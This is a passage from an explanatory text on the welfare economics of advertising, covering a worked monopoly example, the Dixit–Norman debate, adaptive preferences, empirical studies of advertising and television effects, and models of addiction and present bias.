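where p is the price in dollars and q is the number of bottles. Each bottle costs $2 to make. An additional bottle adds 10 − 0.08q to the firm's revenue, because the firm has to lower the price of all the others slightly to sell it. The firm earns most when this equals the $2 cost, which gives q = 100 and p = 6. Its profit is (6 − 2) × 100 = 400.

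A campaign costing $80 a week then makes every bottle worth a dollar more to the people who buy it. Demand rises to p = 11 − 0.04q. The firm sets marginal revenue, 11 − 0.08q, equal to its marginal cost of $2 and sells an average of 112.5 bottles a week at $6.50 each. Its weekly profit is (6.50 − 2) × 112.5 − 80 = $426.25, which is $26.25 more than before the campaign.

Consumer surplus measures how well the buyers did. It is what the bottles are worth to them minus what they pay. In dollars, q bottles are worth 10q − 0.02q² by the old tastes and 11q − 0.02q² by the new ones. Buyers paid a total of $600 before the campaign and $731.25 after it. The table gives the results in dollars, to one decimal place.

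| Tastes used | Buyers' surplus before | Buyers' surplus after | Change for buyers | Change in profit | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tastes throughout | 800 − 600 = 200 | 871.9 − 731.3 = 140.6 | −59.4 | +26.3 | −33.1 |
| New tastes throughout | 900 − 600 = 300 | 984.4 − 731.3 = 253.1 | −46.9 | +26.3 | −20.6 |
| Old tastes before, new tastes after | 800 − 600 = 200 | 984.4 − 731.3 = 253.1 | +53.1 | +26.3 | +79.4 |

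Buyers lose whether we use their old tastes or the ones the campaign gave them. They appear to gain only in the mixed calculation, which values the earlier sauce by the old tastes and the later sauce by the new ones. The mixed total is $100 higher than the total by new tastes because it adds a dollar of value for each of the 100 bottles people were already buying, even though the sauce in those bottles hasn't changed.

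A before-and-after satisfaction score uses the mixed method. Customers surveyed in January and again in December judge the product each time by the tastes they have then. The streaming service's rise from 3.5 to 4 was measured this way. Developers who tune an AI system to raise its users' ratings must choose among the same standards.

### Why the seller advertises too much

Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman explained the two negative totals in a 1978 article. They argued that economists could judge welfare by tastes from before or after a campaign, as long as they used the same tastes for both situations. They concluded that a monopolist whose advertising raises the price advertises too much, even by the tastes that the advertising produced.

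The hot sauce example shows why. The firm earns 4.50 on each of 12.5 additional bottles, which is 56.25, and collects another 50 cents on each of the 100 bottles it was already selling, which is 50. After paying 80 for the campaign, it gains 26.25. It would have lost money without the 50, which is only a transfer from the buyers.

The campaign's benefit to buyers and seller together, before subtracting the cost of the campaign, is the value of the additional bottles minus the 25 it costs to make them. This benefit is 59.4 by the new tastes and 46.9 by the old ones. The firm, however, would pay up to 106.25 for the campaign. If the campaign costs between about 60 and 106, it is profitable for the firm but wasteful by either set of tastes.

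In general, for a small increase in advertising, Bagwell gives Dixit and Norman's result as

change in welfare ≈ change in profit − (units already sold × rise in price).

A monopolist that sets its advertising budget to maximize profit spends until the last dollar adds nothing to profit. The first term is then zero, so the last dollar of advertising reduces welfare by the size of the transfer. The choice between old and new tastes barely matters here, because the two standards differ only over the few additional units.

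Persuasion isn't always wasteful, because a monopolist charges too much and so sells too little. If a bottle costs $2 to make and sells for $6, somebody who would have paid $5 goes without. A campaign that leads people to buy more can therefore do some good even by their old tastes, which is why the benefit was positive before subtracting the campaign's cost.

The result also depends on the price going up. Bagwell finds mixed evidence that advertising raises prices in markets with several firms. But these firms have another reason to overspend on advertising, which is to take customers from each other, and Dixit and Norman find that advertising can then be excessive even if prices fall.

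If the price stays the same, whether buyers gain or lose again depends on which tastes are used to judge the sale. Suppose a different campaign makes every customer want an eighth more sauce at any given price. The firm still charges $6 and sells 112.5 bottles, which adds $50 to its profit before the cost of the campaign. If the campaign costs $50, the firm breaks even on it, and buyers lose about $3 by their old tastes or gain about $3 by their new ones. Schmalensee objects more generally that anyone who takes tastes before advertising as the "true" ones will conclude that there is too much advertising, while anyone who uses the tastes people would have after unlimited advertising will conclude just as quickly that there is too little. In his view, economists who call purely persuasive advertising excessive are making a value judgement and should say so.

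### Should the dollar of extra value count?

According to Bagwell, Fisher and McGowan (1979), in *Advertising and Welfare*, a two-page comment on the article, objected that Dixit and Norman had left out the direct effect of advertising on consumers, who may value the prestige of a well-known brand. If the hot sauce campaign made every bottle worth a dollar more, then the 100 on existing purchases is a gain and the mixed total is correct. The market would then supply too little advertising. The campaign would create 159.4 of value before its cost, but the firm would get only 106.25. The firm would therefore turn down a campaign costing 120, although buyers and seller together would gain 39.4.

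Dixit and Norman's reply (1979), also titled *Advertising and Welfare*, appeared in the journal directly after the comment. Their case against counting such gains goes back to the original article. Schmalensee reports that they considered it improper to count an increase in the subjective value of the same goods. Goddard (1996) explains their reasoning in *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*. Advertising changes the utility function, so the demand curves before and after it come from different functions, and economists can't measure a gain by comparing them. That would be a bit like trying to show that tea has improved by comparing how much two people like it.

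Becker and Murphy's theory avoids this difficulty by giving each person one unchanging utility function that includes the advertisements, but this alone doesn't make the mixed total valid. A demand curve shows how much better off people are with a product than without it, but not whether the campaign has made being without it worse. The teenager's shoes went from adding 2 to adding 6 while his life got worse. So the whole 100 is a gain only if people who never buy the sauce are no worse off for having seen the campaign. This is plainly false for a campaign that works by making people feel left out.

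Counting the direct effects of advertising on consumers doesn't always favour advertisers, either. In the work Goddard was discussing, Julian Alston, James Chalfant and Nicholas Piggott counted these effects when they estimated how meat advertising affected Australian consumers. They found consumer losses more than ten times as large as Dixit and Norman's method gave, enough to turn a net benefit to society into a net loss.

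Shapiro (1980) showed that Dixit and Norman's conclusion about tastes after advertising needn't hold when there is more than one consumer. Suppose that Anna values a bottle at $6.10 and buys it at $6, while Ben values it at $5 and doesn't. The campaign doesn't change Anna's valuation but raises Ben's to $9. The price rises to $6.50, so Ben buys a bottle and Anna stops. Sales haven't changed, but by the new tastes the bottle now goes to somebody who values it at $2.90 more. Dixit and Norman's calculation leaves out this gain because it assumes that the bottles were already going to the people who would value them most after the campaign. The gain is zero in the hot sauce example, where everybody's valuation rises by $1, but it could be large for an advertisement that tells people about something they had never heard of.

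In the textbook chapter *Advertising and Welfare*, Tremblay and Tremblay (2012) use the buyer's tastes from before the advertising if it was purely persuasive, and the tastes from afterward if it was informative. In their example, someone who eats broccoli without knowing that it is healthy still gets the health benefits, so the later, better-informed valuation is the right one even for the broccoli eaten earlier.

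The distinction between informing and persuading is sensible, but it can be hard to apply because one advertisement may do both. Stigler and Becker remark that a plain and accurate offer to sell a genuine dollar bill for ten cents would be highly persuasive. Steedman suggests a better distinction, between what people believe a product will do and how much they care about it. Beliefs about broccoli can be true or false, but it is much less clear that there is a true answer to how much anybody should care about fashion.

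### Wants that shrink to fit

If the buyers are worse off by both their old and new tastes, we don't have to choose between the two to judge the sale. Steedman describes an even simpler case, in which sellers use some of their own goods for promotion and get better terms of trade as a result. If the sellers end up with more of every good, the buyers must end up with less of every good, so they are worse off by any tastes that favour having more.

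The streaming service is a harder case because the two consistent methods disagree, and more arithmetic won't resolve the disagreement. Suppose a typical listener gives the original playlists 3.5 and would have given background music 2. A year later she gives the background music 4 and would give the old playlists only 3. She lost 1.5 points from the switch if we judge by her old tastes, but gained 1 point if we judge by her new ones. The survey shows a rise of half a point.

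Her new taste is an adaptive preference, a want that has shrunk or moved to fit what is available. The social theorist Jon Elster made the idea well known in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a social arrangement that has shaped those wants. He was concerned with wants that adjust without the person noticing or choosing it. He did not object to people deliberately training themselves to want less, as a Buddhist might.

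The economist Amartya Sen observed that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time often learn to take pleasure in small things and stop hoping for what they can't have. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which widowers were far more likely than widows to say that their health was poor. He took this as a sign of how little the widows had come to expect, not of better health.

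Current wants mislead most when people have adaptive preferences, meaning they have come to want only what is available. We usually learn that people lack something from their complaints, and these people have stopped complaining. A supplier can take away the good option, wait, and then find that hardly anyone asks for it. By contrast, a shopper who has learned to want an overpriced hot sauce can at least see from her bill what the change is costing her.

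But if observers may set aside what people say they want, it is hard to know where they should stop, because everybody's wants have adapted to something. A man of fifty who no longer minds that he will never play football for his country has not been harmed. People with serious disabilities often rate their lives more highly than healthy outsiders expect, and they know what those lives are like better than an outsider who puts their ratings down to low expectations. A theory of adaptive preferences can easily become an excuse for paternalism towards people whose wants are considered deluded.

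But doubting a satisfaction score is a much smaller step than overriding a choice. We can doubt that the listener's rating of 4 proves good service without taking away her background music. Offering the better recordings again wouldn't override anyone's choice either. Steedman adds that opponents of paternalism gain nothing by ignoring the fact that businesses spend money on changing people's preferences. The listener's earlier wish for good music was also a preference, and the service disregarded it to save money. A consistent opponent of paternalism has some reason to object to that too.

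### When the later self is the better judge

Some changes of taste, such as those that come from education, are best judged afterwards. A six-year-old who would rather watch cartoons than learn to read is a poor judge of reading, because she doesn't know what it is like. Steedman cites the philosopher James Griffin's view that it is more valuable to satisfy well-informed preferences than ill-informed ones. By that standard, her opinion at twenty should count for more, because by then she knows what reading is like. She has also lost very little by learning to read, since she can still watch cartoons.

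The buyer's gratitude is weaker evidence of a good sale than her knowledge, since cult members are often glad they joined. Stigler and Becker's account of acquired taste doesn't distinguish such cases, because it treats a taste for background music just like a taste for Bach. A more useful test is whether the person can still compare the alternatives, and whether learning to like one thing has spoiled another, as it has for the café's regulars, who can no longer enjoy plain espresso.

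Elster observed that adapted wants tend to reverse when circumstances do, while wants that come from experience tend to last. Suppose a woman prefers the country while she lives there, the city after she moves, and the country again after she moves back. She has probably just adapted to wherever she was living. If she still prefers the city after moving back, she has probably learned something about the two places.

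A buyer's later judgment, even if well informed, does not always settle whether a sale was good for them. Steedman imagines a person who would slightly prefer one situation to another if informed, but strongly prefers the other when uninformed, and asks how to combine the two rankings. A boy who hates five years of compulsory piano lessons may be mildly pleased at thirty that he can play. He knows more about music at thirty than he did at ten, but he had to sit through the lessons as a child, and it seems wrong to say that his misery didn't count because he later came to like the piano.

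The café could apply Elster's test by serving some of its regulars good espresso again, at the same price, until they get used to it, and then letting them choose. If most went back to the syrup, that would be decent evidence that they had discovered something they like. The owners have little reason to try this, since every customer who rediscovered good coffee would cost them money.

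## What advertising has been shown to do to demand

If a toothpaste company's sales rise by 2 percent after an advertising campaign, the new customers may all have switched from other brands, without any increase in total demand for toothpaste. Or people may be buying more toothpaste and a little less of something else. Or the campaign, along with thousands of others, may have made people want more of everything, so that they save less, work longer hours or feel poorer on the same income.

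Galbraith's argument depends on advertising creating new wants. Advertising that only moves customers from one toothpaste to another can waste a great deal of money, but it doesn't create the want for clean teeth. Researchers know quite a lot about how advertising affects a brand's sales. They know much less about whether it shifts spending between kinds of goods, and even less about whether it makes people want more in total or leaves them less content.

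### What more advertising does for a brand

Economists usually express the effect of advertising as an elasticity, the percentage change in sales that follows a 1 percent change in advertising. With an elasticity of 0.1, a company that advertises 10 percent more sells 1 percent more.

Advertising elasticities are hard to measure because companies choose when and where to advertise. A soup company advertises in winter, when people would buy more soup anyway. Anyone who simply compares its winter and summer sales will credit the advertisements with the effect of the weather.

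Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, studied this problem for 288 leading American brands of the kind sold in supermarkets and drugstores. They had weekly sales from more than 12,000 shops between 2010 and 2014, and they took advantage of the clumsy way stations sell television advertising. Companies buy as much as 80 percent of it well in advance. Agencies buy in bulk and divide the slots among their clients, and stations sell leftover slots in cheap bundles. A company that wants to advertise in Denver in the second week of March may therefore find no slots free and have to take the third week instead. The researchers adjusted for the usual differences between shops, seasons and months, then checked whether sales were higher where and when a brand happened to get more advertising.

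The elasticities also include purchases that people make months after an advertisement runs. In the main calculation, an advertisement counts for 90 percent as much after one week, 81 percent after two, and so on for a year.

The median elasticity was 0.014 and the mean was 0.023. For two thirds of the brands, the estimate was too close to zero to distinguish from no effect. Without the corrections for shops, seasons and months, the median was 0.030, so about half of the apparent effect came from companies advertising where and when people were already inclined to buy. As a check, Shapiro and colleagues compared counties on either side of the boundary between two television markets, and the median was again 0.014. Shoppers in these counties are probably much alike, but they see different amounts of advertising because companies have to buy it for a whole market at a time.

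The small size of this effect is easier to see in dollars. The median brand in the study had sales of $341 million a year and spent $10.5 million on television advertising. If a brand with both of these figures and the median elasticity advertised 10 percent more, it would spend an additional $1.05 million and its sales would rise by 0.14 percent, or about $480,000. If the manufacturer earned 30 cents on each dollar that shoppers spent, it would get back about $143,000 of the additional spending and lose about $900,000.

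That imaginary brand is fairly typical. Even when Shapiro and colleagues assumed that manufacturers earn 40 cents on each dollar of sales, more than 80 percent of brands lost money on a typical week's advertising. It is less clear whether these brands would do better with no advertising at all. With an assumed 30 cents, about a third of the brands seemed to gain from their advertising as a whole, but for most brands the estimates were too uncertain to tell a profit from a loss.

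These results are about established products. Advertising may well bring a higher return for a company that is launching an unknown product, or for one that can choose which households see its advertisements. Shapiro and colleagues mention household-level targeting as a way television advertising might become profitable, though they also cite earlier research that found poor returns to online advertising.

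### Experiments with cable television

The best check on these estimates comes from experiments in the 1980s, in which researchers used cable television to show households in the same market different advertising and recorded what each household bought. Lodish and colleagues (1995) analysed 389 of these tests in *How TV-Advertising Works*. Researchers randomly chose which households saw more advertising, so influences such as the weather affected both groups equally. According to Shapiro and colleagues, the average elasticity for established products in this research was 0.05, about twice the mean in their own study but far below the average of more than 0.15 reported in reviews of the published literature.

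The table applies these elasticities to the imaginary brand, which spends an extra $1.05 million on advertising and earns 30 cents on each dollar of sales.

| Elasticity | Source | Additional sales | Earnings on those sales | Gain or loss after paying for the advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.014 | Shapiro and colleagues, median | $0.48 million | $0.14 million | −$0.91 million |
| 0.023 | Shapiro and colleagues, mean | $0.78 million | $0.24 million | −$0.81 million |
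| 0.05 | Cable experiments | $1.71 million | $0.51 million | −$0.54 million |
| 0.15 | Reviews of published studies | $5.12 million | $1.53 million | +$0.48 million |

One explanation Shapiro and colleagues offer for why companies spend so much on advertising is that managers believe the figure in the last row, which makes advertising look like a bargain. The published figures may be too high because journals prefer striking results, and because some studies didn't correct properly for problems like the soup company's. Another explanation is that managers whose careers depend on a campaign would rather not find out that it failed.

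If so, the large advertising budgets that impressed Galbraith are poor evidence that advertising works. Companies can be wrong about this for a long time because brand managers rarely see what would have happened without the advertising.

Although the average effect of advertising is low, a few campaigns seem to raise sales a lot while many do very little. Lodish and colleagues found that raising a brand's advertising budget relative to its competitors' did not generally increase sales, but changing the message or the choice of media made success more likely for some kinds of product. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How and When Advertising Works*, an undated summary of Lodish's research, sales rose by an average of 18 percent when a campaign worked, and the effect often lasted for more than two years. Campaigns that didn't work at first didn't work later either. Some of that 18 percent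 is probably luck, because selecting the winners from hundreds of small tests, each with at most 3,000 households, will include campaigns that merely coincided with a good few months.

It isn't clear whether advertising has become weaker since then. The lower elasticities that Shapiro and colleagues found would fit a decline since the 1980s. But *An Update of Real-World TV Advertising Tests*, by Hu, Hayati and colleagues, reports that earlier cable tests, completed between 1982 and 2003, suggested that advertising for established products became more effective from the mid-1990s.

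### Loyalties that people take with them

People can also prefer a brand for reasons that have little to do with its current advertising. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, studied American shoppers who had lived in different places. Suppose two neighbours use the same supermarket, but one grew up in a city where a different coffee was the favourite. Both now see the same shelves, prices and advertisements. If newcomers like this one keep buying their old city's favourite, the reason must be something they brought with them.

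Bronnenberg and his colleagues found that brand preferences last a very long time and explain 40 percent of the differences in brands' market shares from place to place. Their simulations suggest that they give established companies a durable advantage and make it hard for new ones to enter the market.

This is good evidence that people learn their tastes for brands, which Hayek would have conceded. It is weaker evidence about advertising, because a person's past also includes the coffee her parents drank and the thousands of cups she has drunk herself. But it does suggest that elasticities could leave out long-term effects of advertising. Shapiro and colleagues counted sales for up to a year after an advertisement. If a commercial helps a student choose her first brand of coffee and she buys it for the next thirty years, nearly all of the commercial's effect comes after that first year.

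### When one brand gains, who loses?

A rise in one brand's sales may come entirely from its rivals, so brand elasticities don't show whether advertising increases demand for a whole kind of good. One way to find out is to look at rivals' sales. Shapiro and colleagues estimated how each brand's sales respond to advertising by its leading competitor. About 10 percent of brands clearly gained from the competitor's advertising, about 10 percent clearly lost, and for the rest the effect was too small or uncertain to classify. Some advertising apparently takes customers from rivals and some brings new ones to the whole category, and the researchers doubt that anyone could predict which will happen to a given brand.

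Another approach is to compare people who saw a lot of advertising for some kinds of goods with people who saw none. This is nearly impossible in a country where everyone watches television, but East Germany had both groups for more than thirty years.

### East Germans who could watch Western television

East German television showed propaganda and Soviet films, and carried no advertising until shortly before reunification. Most East Germans could also receive West German television, and they watched it enthusiastically. But about a tenth of the population lived too far from the western transmitters or behind hills that blocked the signal. Dresden, in the Elbe valley, was one such place, and people nicknamed it the "valley of the clueless". In a 1985 survey of young East Germans, 66 percent of those in districts with reception watched Western television every day, compared with 6 percent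 in the district of Dresden.

The viewers generally couldn't buy the things they saw until Germany reunified in 1990. *A Tear in the Iron Curtain* (Bursztyn and Cantoni, 2016) used a 1993 survey of about 9,300 East German households to see whether the years of advertising still had an effect. The soup company's problem doesn't arise here, because Western companies weren't aiming their advertisements at people across the border, and the two parts of East Germany had been much alike in income, savings and industry.

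Bursztyn and Cantoni found no sign that Western television had made people spend more in total. Households that had received it had about the same incomes, total spending and savings as households that hadn't, and they were no more likely to be paying interest on consumer credit or an overdraft. The estimates largely rule out an increase in total spending of more than about 2 percent.

The households did differ in what they bought. During the 1980s the main West German channel had shown nearly seven minutes of advertising a day for food and drink, almost three minutes for body and mouth care, and eight seconds for clothes. For each daily minute of past advertising for a kind of good, households with reception spent about 1.5 percent more on it than households without. Body-care products therefore gained a little over 4 percent compared with goods that the channel hadn't advertised. Since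 total spending was the same, households with reception must have spent less on other goods.

By 1998 the effect had fallen to about a seventh of its earlier size, and in the full sample Bursztyn and Cantoni could no longer distinguish it from zero. They could still detect it in one smaller sample of places where the signal had been moderately close to the limit of reception.

The evidence on kinds of goods rests on only eleven categories, and food and soap differ from cars and holidays in many ways besides their advertising. The effect also disappeared when Bursztyn and Cantoni looked only at places where the signal was very close to the limit. They reply that many people just on the better side of the limit could barely get a picture, so the comparison was between almost no Western television and none. This explanation is reasonable, and the effect survived several other checks, including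 one for distance from West Germany, though with less certainty.

The finding on total spending counts against Galbraith, as Bursztyn and Cantoni point out, but perhaps less than it seems to. They allow that an effect might have faded by 1993, or that households might have wanted to spend more but been unable to. Dresden had also been getting Western television for about three years by then, so if television makes people want more while they are watching it, people there had had time to catch up.

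A more basic difficulty is that total spending is a poor measure of total wants. If television makes a household want more things but its income stays the same, it may spend as much as before and have more unmet wants. Bursztyn and Cantoni would have noticed if such households had earned more, saved less or borrowed, but not if they had just felt worse off.

### Television comes to American towns

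A natural experiment in the United States led to a different conclusion about total demand. In 1948 the Federal Communications Commission stopped issuing licences for new television stations while it worked out how to allocate frequencies. The unexpected freeze lasted until 1952, so some places got television years before others.

*Television and American consumerism* (Kim, 2022) compared retail sales growth in counties with and without television during the freeze. Sales rose by 3 to 4 percent more in the counties that had it. Cars alone accounted for a third of the difference, and television advertising raised sales growth only for durable goods. That pattern would fit the emulation that Galbraith described, since neighbours can see a new car but not which brand of soap a household uses.

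Retail sales leave out rent and many services, so part of the increase could be money that people would otherwise have spent elsewhere. But a 3 or 4 percent increase in total retail sales is much more than a shift between competing brands.

Kim's result and the East German one can both be right. Kim compared places that had television with places that didn't have it yet, while Bursztyn and Cantoni studied people three years after the difference in their television access had ended. An American family that saw a car on television in 1950 could also go to a dealer right away, whereas an East German family that saw one in 1980 couldn't act on it for ten years, by which time its needs may have changed.

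Cigarettes are the clearest case of television increasing demand for a whole kind of good. *Was Television Responsible for a New Generation of Smokers?* (Thomas, 2019) used the same staggered arrival of television. Suppose two cities are alike in size and wealth, but one got television in 1946 and the other in 1950. A person born in 1930 could watch it from the age of 16 in the first city and from 20 in the second. If television encourages teenagers to smoke, people born in 1930 should be more likely to smoke in the first city. People born in 1910 provide a comparison, because they were well past the usual age for taking up smoking when television reached either city.

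Using health surveys from the mid-1960s, Thomas found that each additional year of access to television between the ages of 16 and 21 made a person 0.5 to 3 percentage points more likely to become a smoker. Access at other ages had no clear effect. Thomas estimates that television raised the share of smokers in the population by 5 to 15 percentage points, or about 11 million additional smokers by 1970. Some of the largest estimates of how prices affect the decision to start smoking imply that cigarette prices would have had to fall by 29 percent to produce as many new smokers.

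Thomas also tried a second method, based on the age at which people remembered starting to smoke. Women took up smoking at a higher rate in the year television arrived and the year after, with no such rise in the five years before. This method gives a smaller increase of 1 to 7 percentage points for women, and no detectable effect for men. Thomas suggests this is because the survey reached fewer men and men may remember dates less well. Even if that is right, the lack of a detectable effect for men in one of the two methods is a reason for some caution. It seems fairly safe to conclude that television made more young people smoke, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

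### Programmes or advertisements?

When television reached a town, programmes and advertisements arrived at the same time, so these studies can't easily separate their effects. The difference matters for Galbraith's argument because, if car advertisements made people want cars, the companies that gained from the want had helped to create it. If comedies about suburban families created the want, people learned it from their culture, much as Hayek learned to want novels.

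Thomas can't say whether the programmes or the advertisements led viewers to take up smoking, and in early American television the two effects may not be separable. In 1949, for example, the host Arthur Godfrey chain-smoked Chesterfields throughout his own show and sometimes put aside his script to recommend them, so his viewers were watching a programme and an advertisement at the same time.

The programmes play a larger part in Kim's findings. The start of television also coincided with more local road building and more births, which Kim connects with the suburban family life portrayed in comedies of the time. A couple who move to a suburb and have a third child will want a car even without advertising. The places with television may also have been changing in other ways that Kim's comparison doesn't fully capture.

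Television programmes can sell goods without commercials. Goli, Mummalaneni and colleagues (2022), in *Show and Sell*, studied cigarettes that appeared in American television shows between 2003 and 2006, when tobacco companies could neither advertise on television nor pay for such appearances. They matched the appearances of 15 brands with sales in more than 2,000 shops. Showing a brand raised its sales with an elasticity of about 0.02, close to Shapiro and colleagues' estimate for ordinary commercials. It also raised competing brands' sales by about as much, so the appearances mostly gave viewers a taste for smoking rather than for a particular brand.

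Goli and colleagues estimate that replacing branded cigarettes on television with unbranded ones would have cut total cigarette sales by about 2 percent at most, while removing all smoking from television would have cut them by about 7 percent.

The best evidence that advertisements affect demand separately from programmes comes from East Germany. The goods that gained most were those with the most minutes of advertising, mainly food, soap and cleaning products. Western films and serials must also have shown many cars, clothes and holidays, but these gained less. However, Bursztyn and Cantoni didn't measure how often goods appeared in the programmes, so they can't rule out that the most advertised goods also appeared often in the programmes.

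On balance, advertisements probably shift some spending between kinds of goods. The larger effects come from studies of television as a whole and should not all be attributed to advertising.

### Advertising and life satisfaction

If advertising mainly makes people want what they can't afford, its effect should show up in how satisfied they are. *Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction* (Michel, Sovinsky and colleagues, 2019) combined national figures on advertising spending with surveys of more than 900,000 people in 27 European countries from 1980 to 2011. The surveys asked people whether they were very, fairly, not very or not at all satisfied with their lives.

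Michel and colleagues found that when a country's advertising spending rose, its people tended to report lower satisfaction over the next few years. They compared each country with itself over time and adjusted for changes that affected all the countries in the same year, as well as for national income, unemployment, and people's age, education, marital status and work.

They estimate that a doubling of advertising would go with a fall of 3 percent in life satisfaction. The exact figure is a bit smaller. Their model uses the natural logarithm of spending over the previous three years, and a doubling adds 0.69 to a logarithm. The estimated effect is −0.097 for each unit, which gives

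−0.097 × 0.69 ≈ −0.067

points on a scale from 1 to 4. The average score was 2.98, so this is a fall of about 2.3 percent. Being unemployed goes with a score 0.38 points lower, more than five times as much. But unemployment affects only some people, while nearly everybody sees advertisements.

In these results, the estimated benefit of higher national income tends to be somewhat larger when the calculation includes advertising. This fits Galbraith's argument, since we would expect it if growth made people more satisfied but the advertising that came with it took away some of that satisfaction.

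There are good reasons not to conclude that the advertising caused the discontent, and Michel and colleagues say that their method can't strictly establish causes. The large number of people surveyed adds less evidence than it seems to, because everyone in a country shares the same advertising figure for a given year. With 27 countries and 32 years, there are at most 864 such figures, and a country's figure usually changes little from one year to the next.

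Something else might also drive both changes. In a credit boom, for instance, companies might advertise heavily while people run up debts that make them miserable three years later. Michel and colleagues controlled for national income in the current year and the two before it, and the result remained. This removes some of the influence of booms and slumps, but income figures don't measure how much people owe or how secure they feel. Reverse causation, in which companies advertise more to unhappy populations, looks less likely, since past satisfaction did not predict later advertising.

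It is also odd that the large negative effects came from advertising in newspapers and magazines, not television, radio or cinema. If the glamorous people in advertisements made everyone else feel inadequate, television should have had at least as large an effect. Perhaps magazines provoke more envy than other media. But such an unexpected pattern makes it more likely that press advertising was rising and falling with something else that was the real cause.

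The study makes it more plausible that advertising leaves people less content, but it is far from proving it. If advertising does have this effect, sellers have little reason to mind, because the discontent can increase sales, as it did with the teenager's shoes.

### Small changes and long exposure

These studies bear mainly on Galbraith's third premise, that production creates many of the wants it satisfies, and they support a modest version of it. They can't show whether satisfying such wants is worthwhile, which is what his first two premises are about. Sellers can move spending towards the kinds of goods they advertise, and television helped turn many teenagers into smokers. Some evidence suggests that television made Americans buy more in total, while some from East Germany suggests that it had no lasting effect on how much people bought. Hayek was right that an ordinary company can't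 decide what its customers will want, and hardly any of the evidence suggests otherwise.

It would be too quick, though, to conclude from the small elasticities that advertising as a whole has done little. An elasticity describes the effect of slightly more advertising on people who have already seen plenty. The formula that Shapiro and colleagues use shows how different that can be from the effect of all the advertising together. In their model, a brand's sales are proportional to

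(1 + A)^β,

where A is the advertising the brand has built up, with older advertisements counting for less, and β is approximately the elasticity. The median brand advertises enough for a typical household to see one of its commercials about every three weeks. In the units of the study this is 35.5 points a week, and if the brand keeps it up, A settles at about 355. With the median elasticity of 0.014,

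356^0.014 ≈ 1.086.

The brand then sells nearly 9 percent more than it would with no advertising, but 10 percent more advertising would add less than 0.15 percent to sales, because the first few commercials produce most of the increase.

The 9 percent figure is not very reliable, because it is extrapolated from small changes in advertising to no advertising at all. After Shapiro and colleagues removed the differences between shops, seasons and months, the median brand's built-up advertising typically varied by only about 3 percent from its average. The true figure could be much higher than 9 percent or close to zero, since either would be consistent with the same small elasticity.

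The cable experiments have a similar limitation. The households that saw less advertising for one brand of coffee had grown up with coffee commercials and still saw commercials for every other brand. If decades of advertising have taught nearly everyone that a bathroom should contain eight different bottles, both groups in an experiment will own all eight, and the researchers will find no difference.

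Competition between brands can also hide advertising's effect on demand. Suppose two companies share the market for mouthwash and each doubles its advertising. If each campaign takes a few customers from the other company and persuades a few people to start using mouthwash, the gains and losses from switching cancel out. Each company sees only a small rise in sales for the large sum it spent and decides that advertising hardly works. Yet together the campaigns have made more people want mouthwash than either could have alone.

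Hayek found it reassuring that no single producer controls what people come to want. The studies of East Germany and of early American television come closer to measuring the combined influence of all producers than any brand elasticity does, and they found larger effects, at least on young people and cigarettes. But these studies compared viewers with people who had gone years without the same broadcasts, and such comparisons are rare.

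## Products designed to be hard to stop using

Advertisements are meant to change what people want before they buy, but some products also change what people want while they are using them. A smoker who finishes a packet today will want a cigarette more tomorrow. Someone who has played a phone game on every train journey for a month may feel restless on the first journey without it. The seller can profit from this without advertising, and the kind of elasticity researchers estimate for soup and toothpaste would not capture it.

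Economists usually define addiction as a combination of habit formation and a self-control problem. Habit formation means that using something today increases the desire to use it tomorrow. A self-control problem means that a person uses more of something in the moment than they would have chosen in advance. Either can occur without the other, as with a woman who happily runs every morning (habit formation) or a wedding guest who eats too much cake (a self-control problem). In an addiction, each makes the other worse, because using too much today increases the temptation to do so again tomorrow.

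### The rational addict

Becker and Murphy tried to explain addiction with habit formation alone. In their theory of rational addiction, which they published in 1988, five years before their theory of advertising, a person's utility on a given day is u(c, S). Here c is how much they consume that day and S is a habit stock, which sums up how much they have consumed in the past. In a simplified form, the stock changes according to

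S tomorrow = (1 − d) × S today + c today,

where d is the share of the habit that wears off each day. Suppose d is a half and a man smokes 10 cigarettes a day. His stock settles at 20, because 10 wear off every day and 10 new ones replace them. If he quits, it falls to 10 the next day, then to 5, then to 2.5.

A larger stock of past smoking makes the next cigarette worth more to the smoker, which is what makes smoking a habit. In a harmful addiction, a larger stock also makes him worse off overall, because his health suffers and each cigarette gives him less pleasure than it used to. Stigler and Becker's music lover also has a stock, but it makes his life better.

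The addict in Becker and Murphy's model is rational because he foresees the effects of his habit and plans for them. Before smoking a cigarette, he weighs the pleasure against the damage to his health and the stronger craving he will have later, and he smokes only if he judges it worthwhile overall. If he hears that cigarettes will cost more next year, he starts cutting down now so that his craving will be weaker when the price rises.

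It follows that his addiction doesn't harm him by his own standards. He may be miserable and envy people who never started, but given his past, smoking is part of the best plan open to him, and anybody who takes his cigarettes away makes him worse off. Becker and Murphy accepted that unhappy people often turn to addictive goods, but argued that they would be unhappier without them. On this view, a government may have reasons to tax smoke that bothers the neighbours or to correct false beliefs about cancer, but it has no reason to protect an informed smoker from himself.

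For the theory to hold, a fifteen-year-old smoking a first cigarette must foresee what the craving will be like at forty, which is a lot to expect. A more basic problem is that even people who foresee everything correctly may fail to carry out their plans.

### Refusing in advance and accepting in the moment

Suppose that staying up late with a phone gives a woman a benefit worth 10 tonight and does harm worth 12 tomorrow, when she is tired at work. She gives anything that happens after today 0.7 of its full weight. Yesterday the benefit and the harm both lay in the future, so she valued the late night at

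0.7 × 10 − 0.7 × 12 = −1.4,

and decided to go to bed early. Tonight the benefit is immediate and only the harm is still in the future:

10 − 0.7 × 12 = 1.6.

So she stays up. She has learned nothing new since yesterday, and the late night is no more fun than she expected.

Economists call this present bias. It is different from ordinary impatience, as the table shows.

| Weight given to the future | Value judged the day before | Value judged in the moment | Result |
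|---|---|---|---|
| Every day counts fully | 10 − 12 = −2 | 10 − 12 = −2 | Refuses both times |
| Each day counts 0.7 times as much as the one before it | 0.7 × 10 − 0.49 × 12 = 1.12 | 10 − 0.7 × 12 = 1.6 | Accepts both times |
| Today counts fully and all later days count 0.7 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.7 × 12 = −1.4 | 10 − 0.7 × 12 = 1.6 | Refuses, then accepts |

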